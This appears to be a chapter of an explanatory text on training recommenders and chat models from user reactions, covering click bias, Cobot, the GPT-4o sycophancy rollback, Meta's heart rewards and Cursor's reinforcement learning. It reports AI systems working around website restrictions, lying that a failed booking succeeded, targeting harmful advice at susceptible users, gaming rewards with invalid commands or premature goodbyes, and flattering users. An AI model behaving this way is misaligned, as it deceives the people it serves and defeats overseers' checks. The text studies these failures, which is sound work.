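A wrong guess can do more harm when a language model acts as an agent, changing files or sending messages. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete old log files, and the agent finds a folder that may also contain other files. Asking would take a minute of the user's time, while deleting the wrong folder would take ten hours to repair. If p is the probability that the folder is safe to delete, the expected repair time from going ahead is 600(1 − p) minutes. The agent should go ahead only if this is less than the minute it takes to ask, which means p must be above about 99.8%.

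If the agent can instead move the folder somewhere the user can restore it from in two minutes, the expected time lost by going ahead is 2(1 − p) minutes, and the threshold falls to 50%. Making mistakes easy to undo therefore reduces the number of questions an agent needs to ask. The calculation also requires a reliable estimate of p, because an agent that is right 95% of the time when it reports being 99.9% sure will delete too many folders.

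Sometimes the agent should stop even when it is sure what the user wants. If a website blocks automated visitors, the probability p that the user wants the agent to get in anyway may be close to 1. But Horvitz's calculation counts only the value to the user, and the block is there to protect the website's owner. The agent should stop unless someone entitled to lift the restriction gives it permission.

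"Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (Anthropic, October 2026) found that in most reported cases, the company's models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Something had already gone wrong in every reported case, so the cases don't show how often models stop when they should. Measuring that would require counting all the restrictions that agents meet, including the ones they respect.

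### How many questions are too many

A system can also ask too often, as Cakmak's robot did when it asked its teachers a question at every turn. Shaikh and colleagues cite Horvitz's point that constant checking is irritating. In their study, even people whose work depended on understanding the other person asked clarifying questions in fewer than 4% of their messages.

Getting a model to ask more is easier than getting it to ask at the right time. When Shaikh's group added a prompt meant to close the gap between GPT-3.5 and people, the share of the model's messages with a follow-up question rose from 10.8% to 42.3% in the emotional support conversations, compared with 27.9% for people. The share with a clarifying question rose only to 1.2%, and the model's clarifying questions matched the places where people had asked one no more often than chance.

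To find out how readily a system should ask questions, researchers could give people the same tasks with versions that ask more or less readily, then compare the finished work, the time people spent and the mistakes they had to fix. Ratings of single replies can't show this, because they leave out both the benefit of a good question and the annoyance that builds up over many poor ones. The results would probably differ between a request for travel advice and an instruction to delete files, so one threshold for asking is unlikely to suit both.

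It would also help to record how often an answer changes what the system does. Horvitz and colleagues experimented with this idea in Lumière by estimating the value of each missing piece of information. If 99 of 100 users confirm what an agent was about to do, the question is a nuisance when the action is easy to undo, but it may still be worth asking if the hundredth user would otherwise lose ten hours of work.

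## Learning from clicks and ratings in recommender systems

Answering questions takes time, so recommender systems mostly learn from what people click, watch or skip. This gives them far more data than they could get by asking. But a click is weaker evidence of what someone wants than an answer to a direct question.

### From ratings to clicks

One of the first recommenders, GroupLens (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994), worked on Usenet, a network of more than 8,000 discussion groups. Readers rated messages from 1 to 5. If Ann and Ben had given similar ratings in the past and Ben gave a new message a 5, the program would predict a high rating from Ann.

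Getting people to rate messages was difficult. In a pilot test of an earlier version, endorsing a message meant choosing from a menu and closing a window, which took only a few seconds but still much longer than moving on to the next message. Rating a message in GroupLens usually took only a keystroke or a click. GroupLens also recorded how long people spent on each message, though its predictions did not yet use these times.

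Implicit feedback of this kind later became the main source of data for recommenders. It costs almost nothing to collect, and it comes from everyone who uses a site, including people who never rate anything.

Implicit feedback is also harder to interpret. Someone may spend a long time on a page because it is interesting or because it is badly written. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, cite one study in which reading time predicted interest in news stories, and another, on searching for information, in which it varied too much between people and tasks to indicate whether a document was relevant.

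### Where people look and what they trust

Joachims's group recorded students' eye movements while they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more.

The first result might simply have been better, so the researchers ran a second test with 16 usable recordings. They secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole list for others. Separate judges decided which results looked more relevant.

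With the top two results swapped, when the judges preferred the upper result, students clicked on it alone 15 times and on the lower one alone once. When the judges preferred the lower result, students still clicked on the upper one alone 10 times and on the lower one alone 7 times. Only five students saw the swapped results, but the pattern was similar with Google's own order. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because people apparently assume that the search engine has put the best result first.

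People also clicked on less relevant results when the whole list was worse. A click therefore suggests that a result looked better than the others the person noticed, but not that it was good.

Clicks were more reliable when the researchers treated them as comparisons. If someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, they have probably seen all three and preferred the third. These comparisons agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time.

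But these comparisons always favour a lower result over a higher one. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) points out that a program trained on them tends to reverse the existing ranking.

### Correcting for position

A recommender system can correct each click for the chance that the person looked at the item. Suppose a website shows two equally good films to 1,000 people. If 60% of them look at the first film and 30% look at the second, and half of those who look at a film click on it, the first gets 300 clicks and the second gets 150. A program that only counts clicks will therefore rate the first film twice as highly.

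Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the probability that a person looks at an item in that position, which is called the propensity:

estimated appeal = (1/n) × Σ (click / propensity)

Here n is the number of people who visited the page, and "click" is 1 for each person who clicked on the film and 0 for everyone else.

| | First film | Second film |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.6 | 0.3 |
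| Clicks | 300 | 150 |
| Weight of each click | 1/0.6 = 1.67 | 1/0.3 = 3.33 |
| Weighted clicks | 500 | 500 |
| Estimated appeal | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The program needs the propensities, meaning how likely people are to look at each position, but it doesn't need to know who looked at which film. Joachims and colleagues estimated the propensities on a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 positions. If top results get 20 clicks per 100 searches in their usual place but 4 when moved to tenth place, people are about a fifth as likely to look at tenth place as at first. In a live test, a ranking trained on three weeks of weighted clicks did significantly better than the site's hand-tuned ranking.

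The main weakness of the method is its high variance. Suppose a third film is just as good, but only 1% of people scroll down far enough to see it. It will get about five clicks from 1,000 people, and each will count as 100. If it happens to get eight clicks, its estimated appeal is 0.8, and if it gets two, 0.2. In general, if r is an item's true appeal and p its propensity,

variance of the estimate = (r/p − r²) / n

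The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 0.02 for the first film, 0.04 for the second and 0.22 for the third.

In simulations, the method did worse than training on uncorrected clicks when there was little data. With more data, it approached the performance of a program trained on complete human judgments, while the program trained on uncorrected clicks hardly improved.

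A common compromise is to set a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.1, each click on the third film counts as 10 instead of 100. The estimate then varies much less, but it averages 0.05 instead of the correct 0.5.

The correction also depends on accurate propensities. If the program assumed that 20% of people looked at the second film, when 30% did, it would estimate the film's appeal as 0.75. The example assumes that people who look at a film are equally likely to click on it in either position. Trust bias makes this untrue, so it needs a separate correction. Weighting also can't help an item that the site never shows, because nobody can click on it.

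### How a small lead grows

Recommenders usually keep learning from clicks on their own recommendations. Suppose the website puts the film with more clicks first, and one film starts with 11 clicks and the other with 10. In each round, another 1,000 people visit and behave as before.

| | Clicks on the leading film | Clicks on the other film | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 311 | 160 | 151 |
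| After round 2 | 611 | 310 | 301 |
| After round 3 | 911 | 460 | 451 |

A lead of one click has become a lead of 451, although the films are equally good. Even if the other film were much better, and 90% of the people who looked at it clicked, it would get only 270 clicks per round to the leading film's 300, so it would never reach the top. Propensity weighting would put it first after one round, with 270/0.3 = 900 weighted clicks to the leading film's 500.

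Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this feedback loop in a community of 100 people. At each step, ten new items appeared and everyone chose one item. The simulation made several assumptions:

- Each person's tastes stay the same.
- People already know almost exactly how much they would enjoy each item.
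- People favour items near the top of the list. An item in tenth place has to be more than six times as appealing as the top item for someone to choose it instead.
- Nobody chooses the same item twice.

They tested recommenders based on popularity, item properties, friends' choices and patterns in everyone's past choices. For comparison, they included random recommendations and ideal ones based on each person's true tastes.

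They measured how alike people had become by dividing the number of items two people had both chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. If each had chosen ten items, five of them the same, the overlap would be 5/15, or 0.33.

When the recommenders learned from the data only once, people's choices became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference soon disappeared. When the recommenders retrained at every step, all except the random one kept making people's choices more alike than ideal recommendations did, without a matching gain in enjoyment. The people who lost the most enjoyment tended to be those whose choices had become most like someone else's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may suffer most.

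The loss is measured against a system that knows everyone's tastes perfectly, which no company has, so it doesn't mean that people would have been better off without recommendations. In a preliminary test, weighting the data reduced the homogeneity and increased people's enjoyment, so retraining does not have to cause the problem.

Experiments with real people support the idea of a popularity loop. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people download unknown songs from a website. When visitors could see how often others had downloaded each song, downloads became more unequal, and the same song could succeed in one copy of the site and fail in another. But the best songs rarely did badly.

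The evidence on homogeneity is more mixed. In 2020, David Holtz and colleagues reported an experiment on Spotify that compared personalized podcast recommendations with podcasts popular among people of a similar age and background. With personalized recommendations, each person's listening became about 12% less varied, but listening across all users became about 6% more varied. This is consistent with Chaney's simulation, in which the popularity recommender made people most alike, but the experiment doesn't show what repeated retraining does.

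### From clicks to watch time and surveys

Even with a perfect correction for position, a company learns only what people would click on. In 2011, YouTube found that people often clicked on videos without really watching them, and it added watch time to its recommender the following year.

Suppose YouTube shows a misleading video and a cookery lesson 1,000 times each:

| | Misleading video | Cookery lesson |
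|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 200 | 50 |
| Average viewing time | 0.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total viewing time | 100 minutes | 500 minutes |
| Viewing time each time YouTube shows it | 0.1 minutes | 0.5 minutes |

Ranking by clicks scores the misleading video four times as high as the lesson, while ranking by watch time scores the lesson five times as high as the misleading video. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a system that ranks videos by expected watch time. It trains a model to tell clicks from non-clicks, but weights each click by the minutes watched. For the lesson, the model learns odds of 500 minutes to 950 non-clicks, or 0.53, close to the true average of 0.5 minutes per impression.

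Watch time has its own bias, because people tend to spend longer on longer videos. Someone who gives up halfway through a 20-minute video watches for twice as long as someone who enjoys a five-minute video to the end. YouTube said that some creators were responding to the new measure by making longer videos to collect more watch time, while others were making shorter ones so that more viewers would reach the end. It warned that neither tactic would necessarily work.

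YouTube then began to measure satisfaction more directly. According to Fortune (2019), the company changed its recommender in 2016 to take account of surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Arab News reported that YouTube used answers to a large ongoing survey to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently. A model has to make these predictions because most people never answer a survey about most videos. The model therefore does much the same job as a reward model and can make the same kinds of mistakes.

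YouTube still uses clicks and watch time alongside surveys, according to a trade report in Search Engine Journal. Combining several measures makes it harder to succeed on one while failing on the rest, but someone then has to decide how many minutes of viewing a good survey answer is worth.

### Engagement and what people say they want

A person may keep reading something they would rather not have seen. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how often this happens on Twitter, now X. Around that time, the platform ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

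In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations, which measure how much the chronological tweets varied. A difference of 0.47 means, very roughly, that a random tweet from the algorithm's selection would be angrier than a random chronological one 63% of the time, instead of 50%.

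| Outcome | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness after reading | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

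People slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall to those in the chronological feed, but they valued its political tweets less. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was evidently a poor guide to what people wanted from political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then ranked the same 20 or so tweets by whether each person had said they wanted to see more like them. This selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. But partisanship fell mostly because the selection left out tweets from the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. In a further test, breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without leaving out more of the other side's tweets.

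These results come from a small pool of tweets, about half of which the algorithm had already selected for engagement. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% in that survey. But the study compares the two rankings for the same people, so differences in whom people follow can't explain the results.

### Making people easier to predict

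A recommender can also raise its measured accuracy by changing its audience. Suppose half of a news site's visitors click on sport 90% of the time and on politics otherwise, while the other half click equally often on sport and politics. The best prediction is right 90% of the time for the first group and 50% for the second, or 70% overall. If the site shows so much sport that the second group leaves, accuracy rises to 90%, although the recommender is no better at predicting anyone's clicks.

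Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a program would learn to influence its later visitors. A program trained only on its current predictions normally isn't rewarded for this. That can change when developers train many copies at once and regularly replace the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. A copy whose earlier recommendations happened to make its visitors more predictable will score well and be duplicated, even though its own training rewards only current predictions.

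They tested this in a game where cooperating loses half a point now and gains an extra point in the next round. A program with a discount factor of 0 should never cooperate, because it ignores the next round. Programs trained on their own almost never cooperated, but those selected from a large population often did. A different algorithm, which stored an average reward for each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs even without selection.

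The group then simulated a news site. Showing someone an article always increased their interest in that topic, and people who disliked the top article visited less often. Selection among 20 copies made predictions accurate sooner but also changed people's interests more. Krueger and colleagues emphasize that they built these changes into the simulation, so it can show that a training method speeds them up but not that real readers change this way.

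They also tried moving the copies between separate audiences so that no copy would benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple game but not on the simulated news site.

The incentive is more direct when a company trains a recommender to maximize engagement over a long period. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated people whose tastes gradually adapted to what they expected the system to show them. People with certain tastes made less random choices, which made them easier to engage. A recommender optimized for long-term engagement could therefore increase it by moving people towards those tastes.

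To see whether people had benefited, the researchers scored the same choices in three ways: by people's tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
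| Far-sighted, rewarded on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by people's original tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted people's tastes in the same direction, but less. Rewarding the far-sighted recommender on all three scores kept people closer to their original tastes but reduced its engagement by 30%.

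That remedy could also discourage changes people would welcome, such as learning to enjoy jazz. Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which manipulation would be rewarded. They note that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

### Evidence from real users

Field studies give little support to the strongest claims that recommenders change what people believe or want. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues on Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms. It found no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents between two weeks and three months after it began. Other studies found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, which suggests that many were already looking for them.

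These studies don't rule out every effect. If a ranking promotes angry posts, writers may produce more of them for everyone, including an experiment's comparison group, which would make the effect hard to detect. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported a ten-day experiment in which changing how many hostile political posts people saw on X shifted their feelings about the opposing party by only about two points on a 100-point scale. Most of this research is about politics, and people's tastes in music or video may be easier to change than their political loyalties.

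### Remedies and their costs

**Randomized exposure** means showing some items in random positions. This lets a company estimate propensities and gives new items a chance to attract clicks, but some people get worse recommendations. Swapping one result with the top one does less harm than shuffling the whole page, and a company only needs to do it for a small share of visits.

**Holdout groups** are randomly chosen users who keep an older or simpler version of the recommender for months while everyone else gets the new one. Comparing the two groups can reveal slow effects that a one-week test would miss. But the holdout users go without any improvements, and the company has to maintain two systems. The comparison also misses changes that reach both groups, such as posts becoming angrier.

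Long-term measures track, for example, whether people return after a month or still think their time was well spent. They may be closer than clicks to what people value, but the results take a month to arrive, and many things besides recommendations affect whether someone returns. Training a recommender to maximize such a measure also gives it the incentive that Carroll's group studied, which is to shift people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

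User controls let people correct a recommender. YouTube lets viewers remove unwanted recommendations, choose topics and delete videos from their history. Using these controls takes effort, and Milli's group notes that platforms rarely get such direct statements of what people want. Controls also do little for someone who hasn't noticed that their recommendations have changed.

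## Training chat agents on their users' reactions

People also react to chat programs by pressing a thumbs-up button, adding a heart, or complaining that an answer was wrong. Developers can train the programs on these reactions. A group at AT&T Labs did so in 2000, when no program could hold much of a conversation.

### Cobot

The group's agent, Cobot, operated in LambdaMOO, a text-only online world laid out as a mansion. People typed what their characters said and did, and everyone in the same room could read it. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with 5 to 20 people. It was already popular because it counted how often people talked to each other and answered questions about those counts.

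In May 2000, the group let Cobot speak without being spoken to. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, list the nine actions it could choose from:

- Stay silent.
- Start a topic, in one of four ways: by proposing sport, by proposing politics, or by quoting a sentence from the sports or political pages of the *Boston Globe*.
- Start a "roll call", a local word game in which people sign up to a statement such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky. Cobot had two versions, one built from a noun that someone had just used and one from a verb phrase.
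- Comment on the mood of the room, for example by remarking that it was quiet.
- Introduce two people who had not yet interacted in front of it.

Cobot chose one of nine actions every few minutes. Anyone could type a command to reward or punish it. The program also treated some of LambdaMOO's ordinary gestures as weaker signals, so a hug was a small reward and a spank a small punishment. It credited all feedback to the most recent of the nine actions, which was sometimes a mistake because people also reacted to its answers to their questions.

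Cobot learned a separate model for each person and combined the models of whoever was in the room. Isbell and colleagues chose this design partly because people's tastes differed so much that the researchers wanted to build in those differences instead of leaving the program to discover them. A single model that tracked the presence of some 250 people would also have learned slowly, and people who saw no effect would soon have stopped giving feedback. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports under 700 examples of feedback a month. Finally, the researchers expected a few people to do most of the training and didn't want those few to decide how Cobot treated everyone else.

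### Five months of feedback

By October 2000, Cobot had taken 63,123 actions on its own initiative. About one in twenty drew a reaction, which gave 3,171 feedback events from 254 people. Of those people, 218 gave 20 or fewer and 15 gave 50 or more. One person, User M, gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total.

For most people, Cobot learned a policy close to choosing at random, because they had given too little feedback and perhaps had no strong preferences. But it learned the tastes of its most active trainers. User M liked roll calls, and the model for User M chose them 99% of the time, compared with 22% for random choice. User S, who gave 69 pieces of feedback, preferred comments on the room, and the model for User S chose those 38% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice. When a trainer was present, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that person's tastes.

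This limited User M's influence. If User M is in the room with nine people whose models choose at random, and all ten models count equally, the chance of a roll call is (0.99 + 9 × 0.22)/10 = 0.30. It falls back to 0.22 when User M leaves. A single model trained on everyone's feedback would probably have kept calling rolls for people who had never asked for them.

Cobot's average reward fell, although researchers normally judge reinforcement learning by whether average reward rises. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. People in LambdaMOO valued novelty, so an action that once amused them might later bore them. They also saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot once it behaved as they wanted. User M and User S both gave feedback less often over time, although Cobot had learned what they liked.

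The researchers therefore compared the policy learned for each keen trainer with that person's record of rewards, and the two matched closely. The match shows that Cobot had learned what User M rewarded, but not that User M still enjoyed it in October. Opinion in the Living Room was mixed. Some people complained about the extra noise, and Cobot had a command that temporarily stopped it from speaking aloud.

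### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

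The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people gave in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not describe a test without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed.

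Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group that tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the standard and A/B test results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and released the model. It later called this "the wrong call".

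The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about a day.

OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, among other things, so they shared a weakness with the new reward. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those ratings produces more flattery, which also raises the score on a test that counts them. Cobot's researchers had seen the opposite error, with ratings falling while the agent was learning what people wanted. In both cases the average rating was misleading, and people had to look at the agent's behaviour to find out what had happened.

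### How a small weight can reverse a choice

Suppose a woman tells a chat model that she has stopped speaking to her brother because he forgot her birthday. Answer A suggests that she call him. Answer B congratulates her on standing up for herself. One reward model scores the quality of the answers and another predicts whether she will approve:

| | Quality | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
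| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the developer adds approval with a weight w, the total reward is

quality + w × approval

Answer B wins when w is above one third, because 0.6 + 0.9w is then greater than 0.8 + 0.3w. With a weight of 0.2, A wins by 0.86 to 0.78, and with a weight of 0.5, B wins by 1.05 to 0.95.

If another change to the training halves the influence of the quality score, A still wins without any reward for approval, by 0.4 to 0.3. But if the developer also gives approval a weight of 0.2, A scores 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 and B scores 0.3 + 0.18 = 0.48. B now wins, although neither change alone would have altered the choice. The figures are invented, but OpenAI suspected this kind of interaction.

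### Learning whom to flatter

A model can also learn to flatter only the people who respond to it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on reactions from users simulated by another language model. In each round, the Llama model talked with the simulated users, and training made the replies they liked more likely. Carroll had earlier led the study of recommenders that shifted people's tastes.

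In one setting, a user asked the model to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly to hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft and approved when the model encouraged them. The original model had almost always given these users sensible advice, but after a few rounds of training it began to encourage them.

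The group then made only 2% of the users in the second setting susceptible in this way, while the rest approved of good advice. The model learned to identify the susceptible users from the information it had about each person, and it gave harmful advice mainly to them.

Such behaviour is hard to find. If a developer reads 50 random conversations, the chance that none involves a susceptible user is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The trained model also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

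Two remedies had limited success. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when that data made up three quarters of the training set. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about the booking and began to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

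The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. They usually gave the model background information implying that the susceptible users were gullible, though the result held without it. The experiments therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are.

Carroll's simulated recommender did the most damage when it planned far ahead, but these conversations lasted only one or two turns. That makes the result more worrying, because a developer can't prevent this kind of targeting just by limiting how far ahead the model plans.

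### Advice that people like

Experiments with real people support the assumption that many people reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 language models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

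In one of their experiments, 800 people talked with a chat model about a real conflict from their lives. The researchers set up one version to endorse what people had done and another to disapprove of it. The table compares the answers people gave afterwards.

| Outcome | Endorsing version compared with disapproving version |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
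| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the model again | 13% higher |

So people preferred the version that made them less willing to apologize. In another experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgment.

The study measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they later made up with the other person. It also had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproval rather than the flattery.

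In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used a classifier to find conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, let the model make their moral judgments, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare in general traffic, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But conversations that raised moderate or severe concerns received thumbs-up ratings more often than average.

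The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that harm had happened. People who sent a message the model wrote for them and then regretted it gave lower ratings, but people who adopted a false belief still gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

People choose whether to rate a conversation, so these ratings don't represent all users, and they don't show how the same people would have rated a franker answer. Still, the pattern resembles the one on Twitter, where the ranking promoted political tweets that people engaged with but said they didn't want.

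### Training on hearts

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published account of training a chat model on live reactions. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to add a heart. The paper reports that about 0.1% of replies receive one, compared with the 5% of Cobot's actions that drew feedback.

They built a dataset of a million replies, 100,000 of which had hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, so exactly the right answer was labeled the same as nonsense if the user closed the window without reacting. Treating silence as disapproval would have been a particularly bad assumption in LambdaMOO, where trainers went quiet because they were satisfied.

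The hearts were also concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often added one as they said goodbye. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet may be just as pleased but is less likely to send a heart.

Han and colleagues combined the heart model with two others that had learned from hired raters, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They kept the weights of those two at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight for hearts:

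| | No weight | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts comes from an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It amounts to 280 extra hearts per million replies.

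The trained models sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The version with a weight of 0.3 also learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. When a user typed gibberish, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. Both trained versions ended about half as many replies with a question. This model tried to end conversations early because the praise came at the end, whereas Knox and Stone's agents had delayed finishing a task to collect more praise.

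Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in the second week. That doesn't show that earning hearts makes people stay, because someone who already likes the product may both give more hearts and keep using it. The heart model predicted how many hearts a new version would get well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions. A developer can therefore use it to predict before release whether people will react less warmly to a new version, but not whether they will get better help.

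A/B tests may also overstate the benefit if a change pleases users only at first. Cobot's users tired of things that had amused them, and the same could happen with a cheerful tone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges the related mistake of focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's use of the model changes over time. A holdout group, like those recommender companies keep, would help detect such changes.

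### Learning from what programmers keep

A model's charm has less influence on some reactions, such as what users do with the code it writes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its programming model on these reactions. The company collects them for the current version, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version. It repeats this cycle as often as every five hours, so the data are nearly always about the current model's own mistakes, as in DAgger.

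In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are better signs of usefulness than a heart reaction, because a programmer usually has to keep working with the code. They are still indirect, since an edit can stay in the code because nobody has noticed a bug in it.

The model also learned to issue invalid commands, such as malformed requests to read a file, when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained invalid commands, so the model avoided a penalty by issuing one. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures.

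Later, Cursor's model began to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions were presumably useful, but the reward never gave the model a reason to stop asking, and the rate of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. The model had learned to ask too many questions, whereas Meta's had learned to ask too few, and neither reward measured whether a question was worth asking.

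### What users know that hired raters don't

Han and colleagues argue for training on users' reactions because users, unlike hired raters, know what they wanted. A rater comparing two recipes can judge whether they look clear, but a user who cooks one finds out whether it works. Raters also follow the developer's guidelines, so they may consistently overlook something that matters to users but isn't in the guidelines.

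Jackson and colleagues add that a company can simulate a programmer's computer much more easily than the programmer. Training on real users avoids the mistakes of a simulated one. They also argue that a model is less likely to get away with cheating with real users than on a benchmark, because people trying to get work done will object. That is plausible when code doesn't run, but less so for the woman in the birthday example, who may be delighted with the wrong answer.

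Hired raters don't prevent sycophancy either. Williams and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ordinary preference training may contribute to it, although models may also learn it from their initial training text. Hired raters do offer one protection, because a model normally knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't tailor them to one person as it can with a user.

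Developers can get much of the benefit of user feedback without training on it. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its staff could read a sample of the conversations that received one, work out what failed and write a test for it. User feedback also helped OpenAI recognize within two days of the release that GPT-4o had a problem. Reviewing a misleading rating wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but training on it can teach the model to produce more of whatever earned the rating.

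### Safeguards since 2025

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would give more weight to the impressions of people who try the model by hand. These measures address the problem in April 2025 that testers had doubts about the update but no formal reason to block it.

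OpenAI also planned an early trial phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. The results from Cobot suggest some caution, because people who volunteer to train a system may have unusual tastes. OpenAI planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This would help if people come to regret flattery, but it carries the risk that Carroll's group found in far-sighted recommenders.

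Meta's main safeguard was to keep the weight on hearts low. Han and colleagues considered 0.1 a healthy balance and saw no repeated goodbyes at that level. They also suggest, but haven't tested, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. At Cursor, each new version has to pass a set of tests before release. Staff also watch for sudden changes in behaviour, which is how they noticed the falling rate of edits.

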